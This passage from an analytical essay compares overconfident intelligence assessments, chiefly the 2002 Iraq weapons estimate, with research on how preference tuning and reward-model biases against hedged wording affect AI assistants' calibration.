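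First-person expressions of uncertainty lowered participants' confidence in the system and made them less likely to agree with it. They also made participants' answers more accurate, apparently because participants accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The phrase that helped participants most is of a kind that Gaertig and Simmons found makes people think less of an adviser. In preference tuning, raters compare two answers and record which one they like, usually without learning which would have led to the better decision. Training on these ratings could therefore remove wording that protects readers from the assistant's mistakes. The experiment did not test this directly, since participants answered medical questions rather than choosing between drafts,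 but it shows that people may not prefer the wording that helps them most.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell when an assistant is right. Participants read its answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They overestimated the assistant's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the probability the model assigned internally to its answer. People's estimates moved closer to the true accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can evidently use an assistant's expressions of uncertainty when those expressions are informative. The models in the study are now old, so the overestimate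 may be larger or smaller with newer ones.

Longer explanations also made participants more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This complicates any comparison of the two drafts in the border example, because the draft that follows ICD 203 is several times as long as the flat one. A reader might trust it more just because it is longer, whether or not the sentence about the shared source is true. An experiment on intelligence readers would have to hold length constant and vary only the draft's description of its evidence.

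## Inquiries into failed intelligence assessments

Participants in those experiments had little at stake, whereas official inquiries examine assessments that governments acted on. Investigators can also compare an assessment's text with the reports the analysts had. The best-documented case is the American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons. ICD 203 did not exist then, so this section applies its standards retrospectively.

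### The October 2002 estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American agencies' most authoritative joint judgment. Senators requested the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction while Congress was debating whether to authorize war. Estimates typically take three to six months, but officials began work on this one on 12 September, held a single all-day meeting of analysts on the 25th and printed it on 1 October. To save time they skipped the usual review by outside experts, who one official later said would only have been an "amen chorus".

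The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* stated that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons" and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stockpiles after the 1991 Gulf War. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the estimate with the reporting behind it. The committee concluded that most of the major judgments overstated that reporting or were not supported by it, with the section on ballistic missiles an exception.

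Much of the problem was the word "has". Earlier assessments had said only that Iraq could have biological weapons. Analysts knew that Iraq had lied to United Nations inspectors and was buying equipment with both civilian and military uses, but they did not know whether any weapons remained. The committee thought it reasonable to believe that Iraq had kept some, but objected that the estimate presented this belief as knowledge, which under ICD 203 would be a failure to distinguish judgments from information. A CIA analyst told the committee's staff that the sentence should have included "we assess".

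The agencies had shown that they could do better by reporting both the likelihood of a claim and the quality of the evidence for it. In December 2001 they put the chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme at about even, or 40 to 60 percent, and rated the quality of the information behind that figure as "poor".

The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs made Iraq look more dangerous even where it admitted ignorance. It said that analysts were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was so good at hiding them. It did not mention that the missing evidence was also consistent with Iraq having little to hide. Someone measuring caution by counting hedges would have rated the "only a portion" sentence as cautious.

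The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) by the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush appointed, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments on Iraq's weapons. The commission noted that the intelligence estimate on Iraq contained numerous caveats, but in places where they had little effect. For example, its authors admitted on page 13 that they knew even less about the nuclear programme than before the Gulf War, after twice telling the reader that Iraq was rebuilding it. They also attached confidence levels to their judgments but, according to the paper that ODNI released, never defined those levels.

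Both inquiries criticize what they call layering, in which analysts build one judgment on another without carrying the doubts forward. The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq said that the country probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. The claim about the past year depended largely on a judgment that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons between sites in spring 2002. Analysts based that judgment largely on another one, that a certain tanker truck in satellite images was a possible sign of such weapons. A postwar review concluded that the activity in the images was unrelated to chemical weapons.

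Layering can hide much of the uncertainty in a conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on three steps all being right, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right if the previous ones are. The conclusion then has about a 34 percent chance of being right. An analyst who reports only the 70 percent for the last step overstates the conclusion's probability by a factor of about two.

### Curveball

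The estimate cited multiple sources for its claim that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents, but most of the detail came from one man, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service had been questioning him since 2000, and American analysts received 112 reports from these sessions. The estimate described him as "a credible source", but his story later proved to be fabricated.

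Only one American intelligence official had met Curveball before the war. The official, a Defense Department employee working at the CIA, saw him in May 2000 and recalled that Curveball had "a terrible hangover". The official later learned that the foreign intelligence service was having trouble handling Curveball and was still trying to establish whether he was who he claimed to be.

Satellite images showed buildings at the places Curveball had named, which analysts took as confirmation, but the images showed no mobile plants. Some images from 2001 contradicted his account, and analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception. Another source was a defector linked to an Iraqi exile group. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that his information was unreliable and in some instances "pure fabrication", yet the estimate cited him five months later.

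A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that without Curveball's reporting, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for building mobile plants and was trying to buy parts for them. The 2002 estimate gave readers almost none of the information about sources that analysts should now include under ICD 203. The shared source in the border example is a milder form of the same weakness.

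On 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations, the official who had met Curveball read a draft of the speech and sent a written warning to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force. The deputy chief replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, but that they owed somebody a warning if the doubts were sincere. The two men met that evening, but the official's warning never reached Powell. The deputy chief later told the committee's staff that nobody had pressured him and that he had formed his view of the coming war from newspapers.

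### The aluminium tubes and the dissents

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it for a bomb. A day after the CIA first published this view, the Department of Energy's intelligence office, which had the government's nuclear experts, judged another use more likely. Within a month its analysts had found one, 81-millimetre rockets, which Iraq had long made from similar tubes and had told inspectors about.

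The physical evidence suggested that the tubes Iraq wanted were more likely for rockets than for centrifuges. They had the same alloy, length and inner and outer diameters as the tubes Iraq had declared for its rockets, and their walls were more than three times too thick for a centrifuge. CIA analysts nevertheless wrote in July 2001 that the dimensions "match" a centrifuge design from the 1950s, which the committee found incorrect. Over the next year the agency produced at least nine more assessments on the tubes but added no new support for the centrifuge theory. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not challenge them. The Silberman-Robb Commission found a similar fault in the president's daily briefings, which overstated the case through "attention-grabbing headlines" and repetition of questionable data.

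The CIA also relied on the Army's rocket specialists, who told it that Iraq's specifications were too exacting for rockets. The specialists later admitted to the commission that they had not known the specifications of comparable Iraqi, Italian or American rockets.

In the estimate, the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau explained at length why they thought the tubes were for rockets. However, the main text attributed the centrifuge view to "most agencies", which included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not weigh all the sources. The four that do were evenly split. Of those four, only the State Department's bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme at all. Its analysts wrote that the evidence did not make "a compelling case", and the committee agreed.

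A proper analysis of alternatives therefore requires more than including a dissent. Readers also needed to know that the nuclear experts were among the dissenters and what evidence would settle the dispute. An assistant that adds an "alternative views" paragraph to a firm conclusion could leave its reader similarly uninformed.

Within the majority, few people challenged the shared assumption. The agencies had "red teams" and devil's advocates to do this but did not use them. Better tradecraft might still have produced the wrong answer, because even a careful analyst could have judged in 2002 that Iraq probably had weapons. The weapons analysts also neglected Iraq's politics, but the commission thought that considering them would probably not have changed the judgments. The inquiries provide stronger evidence that the estimate concealed its uncertainty than that following the rules would have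 made it correct.

### From the estimate to the public paper

On 4 October 2002, three days after the classified estimate, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified paper on the same subject. Its main judgments were almost identical to the estimate's in order and substance, but it left out many of the qualifications.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
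| Biological weapons programme | "We judge" that all key parts are active | All key parts are active |
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess" that it has resumed | It has resumed |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Possible delivery of biological agents | Bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
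| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; the Air Force disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |
| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy disagrees | "Some" specialists disagree |

The official in charge of the public paper told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had instructed the drafter to avoid the word "we" because he did not know which agency's name would appear on the paper. This removed "we judge" and "we assess", which turned judgments into statements of fact. The committee pointed out that a 1998 paper had avoided "we" by using phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". Other officials said the public paper did not name the dissenting agencies because doing so could have given Iraq a plausible cover story. According to three Democratic senators on the committee, nobody could explain why the phrase about the American homeland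 had been added.

"We judge" is a weak caveat because it marks a claim as a judgment without indicating how probable the claim is. Still, the episode shows that someone can make an assessment sound more certain without meaning to change its substance. People who ask an assistant to shorten or polish a draft are requesting the same kind of edit.

In July 2004, a British inquiry led by Lord Butler reported that the government's public dossier of September 2002 on Iraq's weapons had not made clear the limits of the intelligence behind it. The classified assessments had described those limits more fully. Butler's committee thought readers might have believed that the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was, but it found no deliberate distortion.

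### A vague phrase and a settled hypothesis

The fault in the Joint Chiefs' assessment of the Bay of Pigs plan was vagueness. Their phrase "fair chance" would fail ICD 203's standard on likelihood, and printing the planners' own figure would have prevented the misunderstanding. The episode also suggests that vague drafts, not only overconfident ones, can please readers. A reader who hopes for a particular answer can find it in a vague phrase, and the writer can later claim to have given a warning. Preference tuning could in principle reward vagueness too, since neither a hopeful rater nor a doubtful one would object to it.

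In October 1973 American analysts were too sure that Israel and its neighbours would not go to war. On 6 October Secretary of State Henry Kissinger received an assessment that war was unlikely, when he had already learned from other sources that Egypt and Syria had attacked. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA, described the case in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*.

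Analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilizing, but thought they were training or preparing to defend against an Israeli attack. They reasoned that shrewd rulers do not start wars they expect to lose, and that Egypt needed several years to rebuild its air force. The Israelis thought so too, and Egypt encouraged the belief. But President Anwar Sadat planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles.

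A supervisor of the military analysts later told Davis that they had decided not to panic until they saw "X". When X happened, they waited for "Y", and then for "Z". By the time they saw Z, the war had begun. This is one man's recollection a decade later, but it describes a failure that ICD 203's requirement for indicators could help prevent. An analyst who has written down in advance that X would make war more probable has to explain why X did not change the estimate. Unlike in the border example, the 1973 analysts' main judgment was an exercise and their alternative was an attack, so their draft would have reassured the policymaker.

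Davis thought expertise made matters worse. The head of the agencies' warning committee considered raising the alarm two weeks in a row, but both times he deferred to the CIA's Middle East specialists. Davis saw the same pattern in the September 1962 estimate on the Soviet build-up in Cuba, in which analysts thought Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles there.

### Pressure on analysts over Iraq

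None of these failures shows that analysts wrote what their readers wanted to hear. The Senate Intelligence Committee looked for evidence of this in the Iraq case. Its chairman repeatedly asked analysts to come forward, and its staff asked those they interviewed whether anyone had pressed them to change a judgment. No analyst reported such pressure over Iraq's weapons. The committee also found no evidence that Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA to pressure analysts.

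Only one analyst spoke up at a hearing, and he described a dispute about Cuba. An under secretary of state had berated him for proposing changes to a speech on the country's suspected biological weapons, and six months later asked to have him taken off the subject. The analyst kept his post and did not change his assessment, but his supervisors told him to limit his contact with the under secretary's office.

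The Silberman-Robb Commission also found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. Its members thought policymakers should press analysts harder, "sometimes to the point of discomfort", about what the analysts did not know. They considered such questioning necessary and did not regard it as politicization.

Three Democrats on the Senate committee, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, disputed the finding in a statement attached to the report. They quoted Richard Kerr, who had reviewed the prewar intelligence for the CIA: "There was a lot of pressure, no question". Kerr was referring to repeated requests for the same paper, and he added that nobody had asked analysts to change their judgments. The CIA's ombudsman told the committee that the "hammering" was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

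Much of this pressure concerned Iraq's supposed links to al-Qaeda. Pentagon officials criticized the CIA's work on the subject, persuaded its director to delay a paper, and took their own analysis to the White House. The record of pressure is clearest on this subject, but the CIA's analysts kept their main judgments, and the three senators credited them with holding firm. Analysts overstated the evidence on Iraq's weapons, although investigators found no pressure on that subject.

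That comparison counts against the simple explanation that pressure caused the errors, but it does not rule out influence. One CIA analyst who denied any pressure over biological weapons added that "it might be that our assessments suited what they needed". Policymakers have no reason to push when they already like the answer. Analysts may also lean towards a welcome conclusion without noticing, and asking them about coercion would not reveal it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) said that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

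The inquiries' mandates also limited what they could find. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the commission's statement that it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate committee left officials' public statements to a later phase. The Bush administration blamed its inaccurate statements on faulty intelligence, especially the October estimate. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee eventually found that some of those statements had no basis in the agencies' judgments.

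### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

For recent years, the public record is mainly press reports, official announcements and accounts by former officials. The clearest case concerns Venezuela, whose government President Trump had accused of directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. He used this claim to justify deporting alleged members under a 1798 law. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, judged that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States.

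The New York Times obtained e-mails about the drafting. In one, the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against her or the president. The council kept its main judgment. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was working to end the politicization of intelligence, and the CIA gave a similar reason for its retractions in February 2026.

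Curlee describes a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances from which intelligence officers learn to stay silent if they want to keep their jobs. The request for a rewrite and the dismissals are documented, but the motive for the dismissals is disputed. Any effect on later assessments is even harder to measure, because an analyst who decides not to write something leaves no draft to compare.

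### How far the analogy with preference tuning holds

The analogy between customer pressure and preference tuning holds well on timing, because both reward a text before anyone knows whether it is true. Congress voted on the war within days of receiving the estimate, and raters choose between forecasts before the outcomes are known.

In preference tuning, the rater's choice directly changes how the assistant writes. An analyst's career, by contrast, depends on managers, and the Silberman-Robb Commission found that managers rewarded analysts for the number of papers they produced. That encourages haste and repetition, but it does not reward agreement with the president. The commission also concluded that the analysts had told the president what they believed. If so, Iraq is mainly a case of shared error and gives only limited support to the idea that seeking approval corrupts an assessment.

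A minister may want a particular conclusion, such as that State A will invade, while a rater with no stake in the matter may prefer whichever draft sounds more expert. Training on the preferences of many such raters could make an assistant state its judgements too firmly in general, without favouring predictions of war or peace. To favour the minister's view, the assistant would need some clue to it, perhaps from the wording of the request.

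Analysts also have protections that a single draft from an assistant lacks. Colleagues review their work, other agencies can publish dissents, and an inquiry may later examine the result. In the Iraq case, these protections failed because reviewers shared the same assumption, the public paper left out dissents, and the inquiries came after the war. However, developers can test the same model on thousands of past questions with known answers and then retrain it, which nobody can do with an analyst.

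A further risk arises if many analysts use the same assistant. The commission found that the problem over Iraq was that most analysts thought the same thing, not that they were unaware of what others thought. Drafts from three agencies that used the same model could agree because they share its errors, and a reader might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

### What inquiries leave out

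Governments rarely order inquiries into assessments that proved right. If investigators found unexplained confidence in nine of ten failures, but 90 of 100 successful assessments had the same fault, the fault would not help to predict failure. Although investigators see analysts' settled assumptions only when they have failed, Davis thought that those assumptions serve analysts well most of the time, because events usually continue in the same direction.

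Hindsight adds to the problem, because once people know the outcome they underestimate how hard it was to foresee. The Senate committee's staff tried to counter this by setting aside postwar discoveries, as far as they could, until they had analysed the prewar material. The commission also studied Libya, where it found some intelligence successes, but neither inquiry had a representative sample of assessments. The Canadian forecasts are closer to a representative sample, and their main error was underconfidence.

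## Studies of preference data, reward models and training

Researchers can examine an AI assistant in ways they cannot examine a human analyst. They can count which responses raters chose, score any sentence with a reward model, and put the same questions to copies of a model saved before and after each stage of training. Such experiments can test whether preference tuning causes overconfidence or merely comes before it.

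### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each answer has a score, r, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

> P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores mean an even split. Solving for the difference gives the reward gap that a given split implies:

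> r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters who compare the two drafts in the border example choose the flat one ("State A will invade within 30 days") 60 percent of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

When developers train the assistant on these scores, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because training on the score alone can produce odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The goal is the average reward minus β times the drift. Here β is the penalty weight, and the drift is a standard measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The assistant that meets this goal best gives each answer y the probability

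> p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for that answer and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing two answers removes Z:

> final odds = starting odds × e^([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

With a gap of 0.405 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. An assistant that initially wrote the two drafts equally often would end up writing the flat one about 98% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

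| Raters choosing the flat draft | Flat drafts after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At a weight of 1, the assistant produces each draft as often as the raters chose it, and at lower weights it favors the majority's choice more strongly than the raters did. The raters' majority alone determines which draft it favors. If 60 percent of them chose the draft that follows ICD 203, the same training would make the assistant almost never produce the flat one.

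The figure of 58 to 1 assumes that training reaches the optimum, though developers may stop well before that, and that nothing else about the drafts affects the reward. A bonus of 0.405 for describing sources, for example, would cancel the gap. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the original model wrote the flat draft only once in 100 times, training would raise that to about 37 times in 100.

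The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the 60 percent correctly. Raters often judge each pair only once, so the data record which draft won but not the 60–40 split. A reward model can recover the split only by averaging over many similar pairs. If training fits each pair separately, the winner's share is 100 percent and the formula gives an infinite gap. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, identify a version of this problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formulas above to do without a separate reward model. They show that the standard objective pushes the preferred answer's advantage up without limit, even when the model has no knowledge to support that answer.

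### What raters chose

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined whether raters favour emphatic or hedged language. They counted emphatic phrases, such as "I'm 100% certain", and hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", in the texts that raters chose and rejected in four public comparison datasets used to train an open reward model. The datasets included web answers, summaries and conversations.

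Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the chosen texts and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent. In paired comparisons, plain text won 9 percent more often than emphatic text, while hedged text won 9 percent less often than plain text and 8 percent less often than emphatic text. These raters therefore leaned towards plain statements over emphatic ones, and against hedges.

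This preference would favor the flat draft in the border example, which is a plain statement. Plain wording also conveys confidence to readers. In an experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginning of an AI agent's answer to a hard question about a capital city and asked them to decide whether to rely on it. Participants relied on plain and emphatic answers nearly 90 percent of the time, and on hedged ones about 10 percent.

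In another version of the game, participants saw the agent's full answers and got feedback on each decision. Early on, one group saw five emphatic wrong answers and another saw five hedged right answers. In the rounds where the agent's wording matched its accuracy, the first group made the right choice 86 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the second. The groups were small, but early overconfidence seems to do more lasting harm to a reader's judgment than early underconfidence.

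Zhou and colleagues interpret the counts as a human bias against uncertainty, but the hedged texts may have lost because they were worse answers, since people and models tend to hedge when they know less. The counts can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and the differences are small. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to keep the answer fixed and change only the phrase around it.

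### What reward models score highly

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can easily make that change with one. Zhou and colleagues used OpenAssistant's open reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, written in 30 common phrasings. Plain statements had an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers means that a rater would pick the plain answer about 360 times for every time they picked the hedged one. Nothing in the preference data is nearly that lopsided. Part of the gap may come from the questions, because hedging about a country's capital looks odd. But the result suggests that a reward model can turn raters' slight preference for plain answers into a strong one before the assistant's own training begins.

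Newer reward models also favor confident answers over hedged ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including OpenAssistant's and the one then at the top of a standard ranking. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6 percent on average.

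First-person hedges like this one also lower people's opinion of an adviser. The experiment did not include a sentence such as "there is about a 70 percent chance", so it is unclear whether reward models would also give lower scores to the wording that ICD 203 requires.

Fein and colleagues think a sound reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and an unhedged wrong one. This ranking makes sense for arithmetic but less sense for forecasts. When the evidence supports a 70 percent chance of invasion, "State A will invade" overstates that chance even if State A does invade. A reward model that followed this ranking and judged correctness by later events would score the unhedged forecast above a hedged one in about seven of ten such cases.

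The same experiments found length biases that could affect the border example. On school mathematics problems, the researchers lengthened correct answers from about 170 words to about 480. OpenAssistant's older model gave the long versions higher scores, but several newer models gave them lower scores, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the older bias. The draft that follows ICD 203 is much longer than the flat one, so a reward model like the newer ones might score it lower for length even if it didn't penalise the hedges.

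Fein and colleagues largely removed the penalty for hedging by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracting it. The corrected models scored plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer and hedged answers higher where they could not, a useful distinction that the penalty had obscured.

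### Confidence scores in reward models and training

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on stated confidence. The researchers started with RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer, along with an instruction explaining the 0-to-10 scale. The scores were drawn at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so they carried no information about the answer.

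The table shows how often three models favoured the high number, or the worse answer. ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model are standard reward models. Tulu 2 is an assistant trained with DPO, and its probabilities can serve as reward scores. The last column shows results for the Llama 3 reward model after the researchers corrected it.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
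| Same good answer: high number scored above low | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| Same bad answer: high number scored above low | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| Bad answer with high number scored above good answer with low number | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |
| No numbers: bad answer scored above good | 8% | 25% | 17% | 18% |

Without numbers, ArmoRM picked the worse answer in 8 percent of pairs. When the worse answer had a high number and the better answer a low one, it did so in 59 percent. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2, so its strength evidently depends on how developers train the reward model.

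Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models rarely include explicit confidence scores, so raters had probably never voted for a high score. The models must have extended to these scores either a preference learned from other wording or an association already present in the underlying language model. Asking raters whether they like "Confidence: 9" would therefore not reveal the problem.

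Leng and colleagues next trained two small assistants, based on Llama 3 and Mistral, with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning method. In one version, none of the training requests asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn requests did. Two corrected versions also included such requests.

One correction retrained the reward model on pairs that differed only in the number, so that a high number raised the score of a good answer and lowered that of a bad one. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its output:

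> adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

The reward on the right is the score for the answer without its confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to an answer's reward if the answer scores one point above the recent average, and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below. Neither correction requires knowing the right answer, because both use the reward model's own ranking instead.

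The researchers measured expected calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. An assistant that states 90 percent confidence for every answer and is right 70 percent of the time has an error of 20 points. The table gives the errors, in points, for the Llama 3 assistant when it answered without written reasoning.

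| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with confidence requests | Corrected reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science questions | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
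| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Leng and colleagues' results for ordinary RLHF are mixed, although they conclude that it worsened calibration. Ordinary RLHF lowered calibration error on four of these six tests. Across both assistants, with and without written reasoning, it lowered the error in 13 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 11. For Mistral, ordinary DPO raised the error in six of 12 comparisons.

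The harm was clearer when training included requests for confidence scores, which left 15 of the 24 errors higher than before RLHF. One would expect this if the reward model's bias towards high numbers were the cause, since the bias can directly affect training only when there is a number to score.

The strongest causal evidence comes from comparing that version with the one that used the corrected reward model. Both included the confidence requests and differed mainly in how the reward model treated confidence. The correction lowered the error in all 24 comparisons, with little change in accuracy. A biased reward model therefore caused part of the overconfidence in these small assistants' stated scores.

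The corrected scores were still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 percent is chance. After either correction, this probability ranged from 49 to 70 percent. On one science test, the corrected Mistral assistant had a calibration error of only 1 point but scored 51 percent on this measure. Its confidence scores were about as uninformative as those of the forecaster who gives every border crisis the same 20 percent chance of invasion.

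### Calibration before and after tuning

Many other studies compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the tuned version its developer released. They usually measure internal probabilities, which the model assigns to possible next words or letters. On a multiple-choice question, these are the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D, which may differ from the confidence it would state if asked.

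OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example of tuning worsening a model's calibration. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the base model's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.007. The error rose to 0.074 after tuning, but OpenAI did not specify which stage of tuning was responsible. In the same report, OpenAI wrote that RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's ability to avoid popular misconceptions, so the tuned model could be more truthful and still have less reliable probabilities.

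This can happen because a base model is trained to match the frequencies in its data, while reinforcement learning rewards shifting probability towards whichever answer scores best. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the aim is then no longer to match how often each answer is right.

The researchers also found that the probabilities a tuned assistant states can be better calibrated than its internal ones. They asked five assistants for their best guesses on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions, and for a probability for each guess. When a model's internal probabilities were unavailable, they estimated them from how often ten repeated attempts gave the same answer. On trivia, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 for the estimated probabilities and 0.024 for the stated ones. ChatGPT's errors were 0.140 and 0.068. The advantage of stated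 probabilities was less consistent for Claude 1 and Llama 2.

Asking for several guesses before a probability often improved calibration further. On the science questions, ChatGPT's error was 0.234 with one guess and 0.065 with four. Considering other answers seems to have limited its overconfidence, which is also one argument for analysis of alternatives. The assistants could also choose from a list of estimative words, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", which the researchers converted into numbers using a survey of 123 people. ChatGPT's choices of words were also better calibrated than its internal probabilities on all three tests.

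These findings are compatible with OpenAI's because Tian and colleagues compared two measures within tuned assistants, while OpenAI compared one measure before and after tuning. When Tian and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2, RLHF generally worsened the internal probabilities. They did not test stated confidence in base models, so they could not tell whether tuning had improved or damaged it.

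Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) filled this gap in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They ran each tuned model with and without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. The results are averages over the six pairs of base and tuned models.

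| Measure | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Calibration error, internal probabilities (points) | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Calibration error, stated percentages (points) | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Calibration error, confidence in words (points) | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

Tuning raised accuracy but worsened calibration on every measure. Stated percentages had much larger errors than internal probabilities, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found. However, the two studies used different tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in each of the four options separately. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that states high confidence in whatever it is shown scores very badly. Tian and colleagues scored only the assistant's best guess. Together, the results suggest that tuned assistants can state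 a reasonable level of confidence in their own best answer but may state far too high a level for an answer someone gives them.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found the same direction of change in seven other pairs, all Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5 models. Calibration error on a harder version of MMLU rose in all seven. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 42.4 to 39.8 percent.

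Huang and colleagues counted the most dangerous kind of error, wrong answers with an internal probability of at least 95 percent. Across five model pairs and more than 22,000 factual questions, these errors were 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. Llama 3.1 went from 38 such errors to 596. It also gave more wrong answers overall, but that explains little of the rise, because the share of its wrong answers given with near-certainty rose from 0.4 to 4.9 percent. The counts for some of the same models are quite different elsewhere in the paper, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact multiples.

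None of these comparisons shows that human preference caused the change in calibration. A developer usually adds example answers, preference tuning, training on checkable tasks and a chat format to a base model before releasing it, and any of these could change calibration.

### Causes that need no human preference

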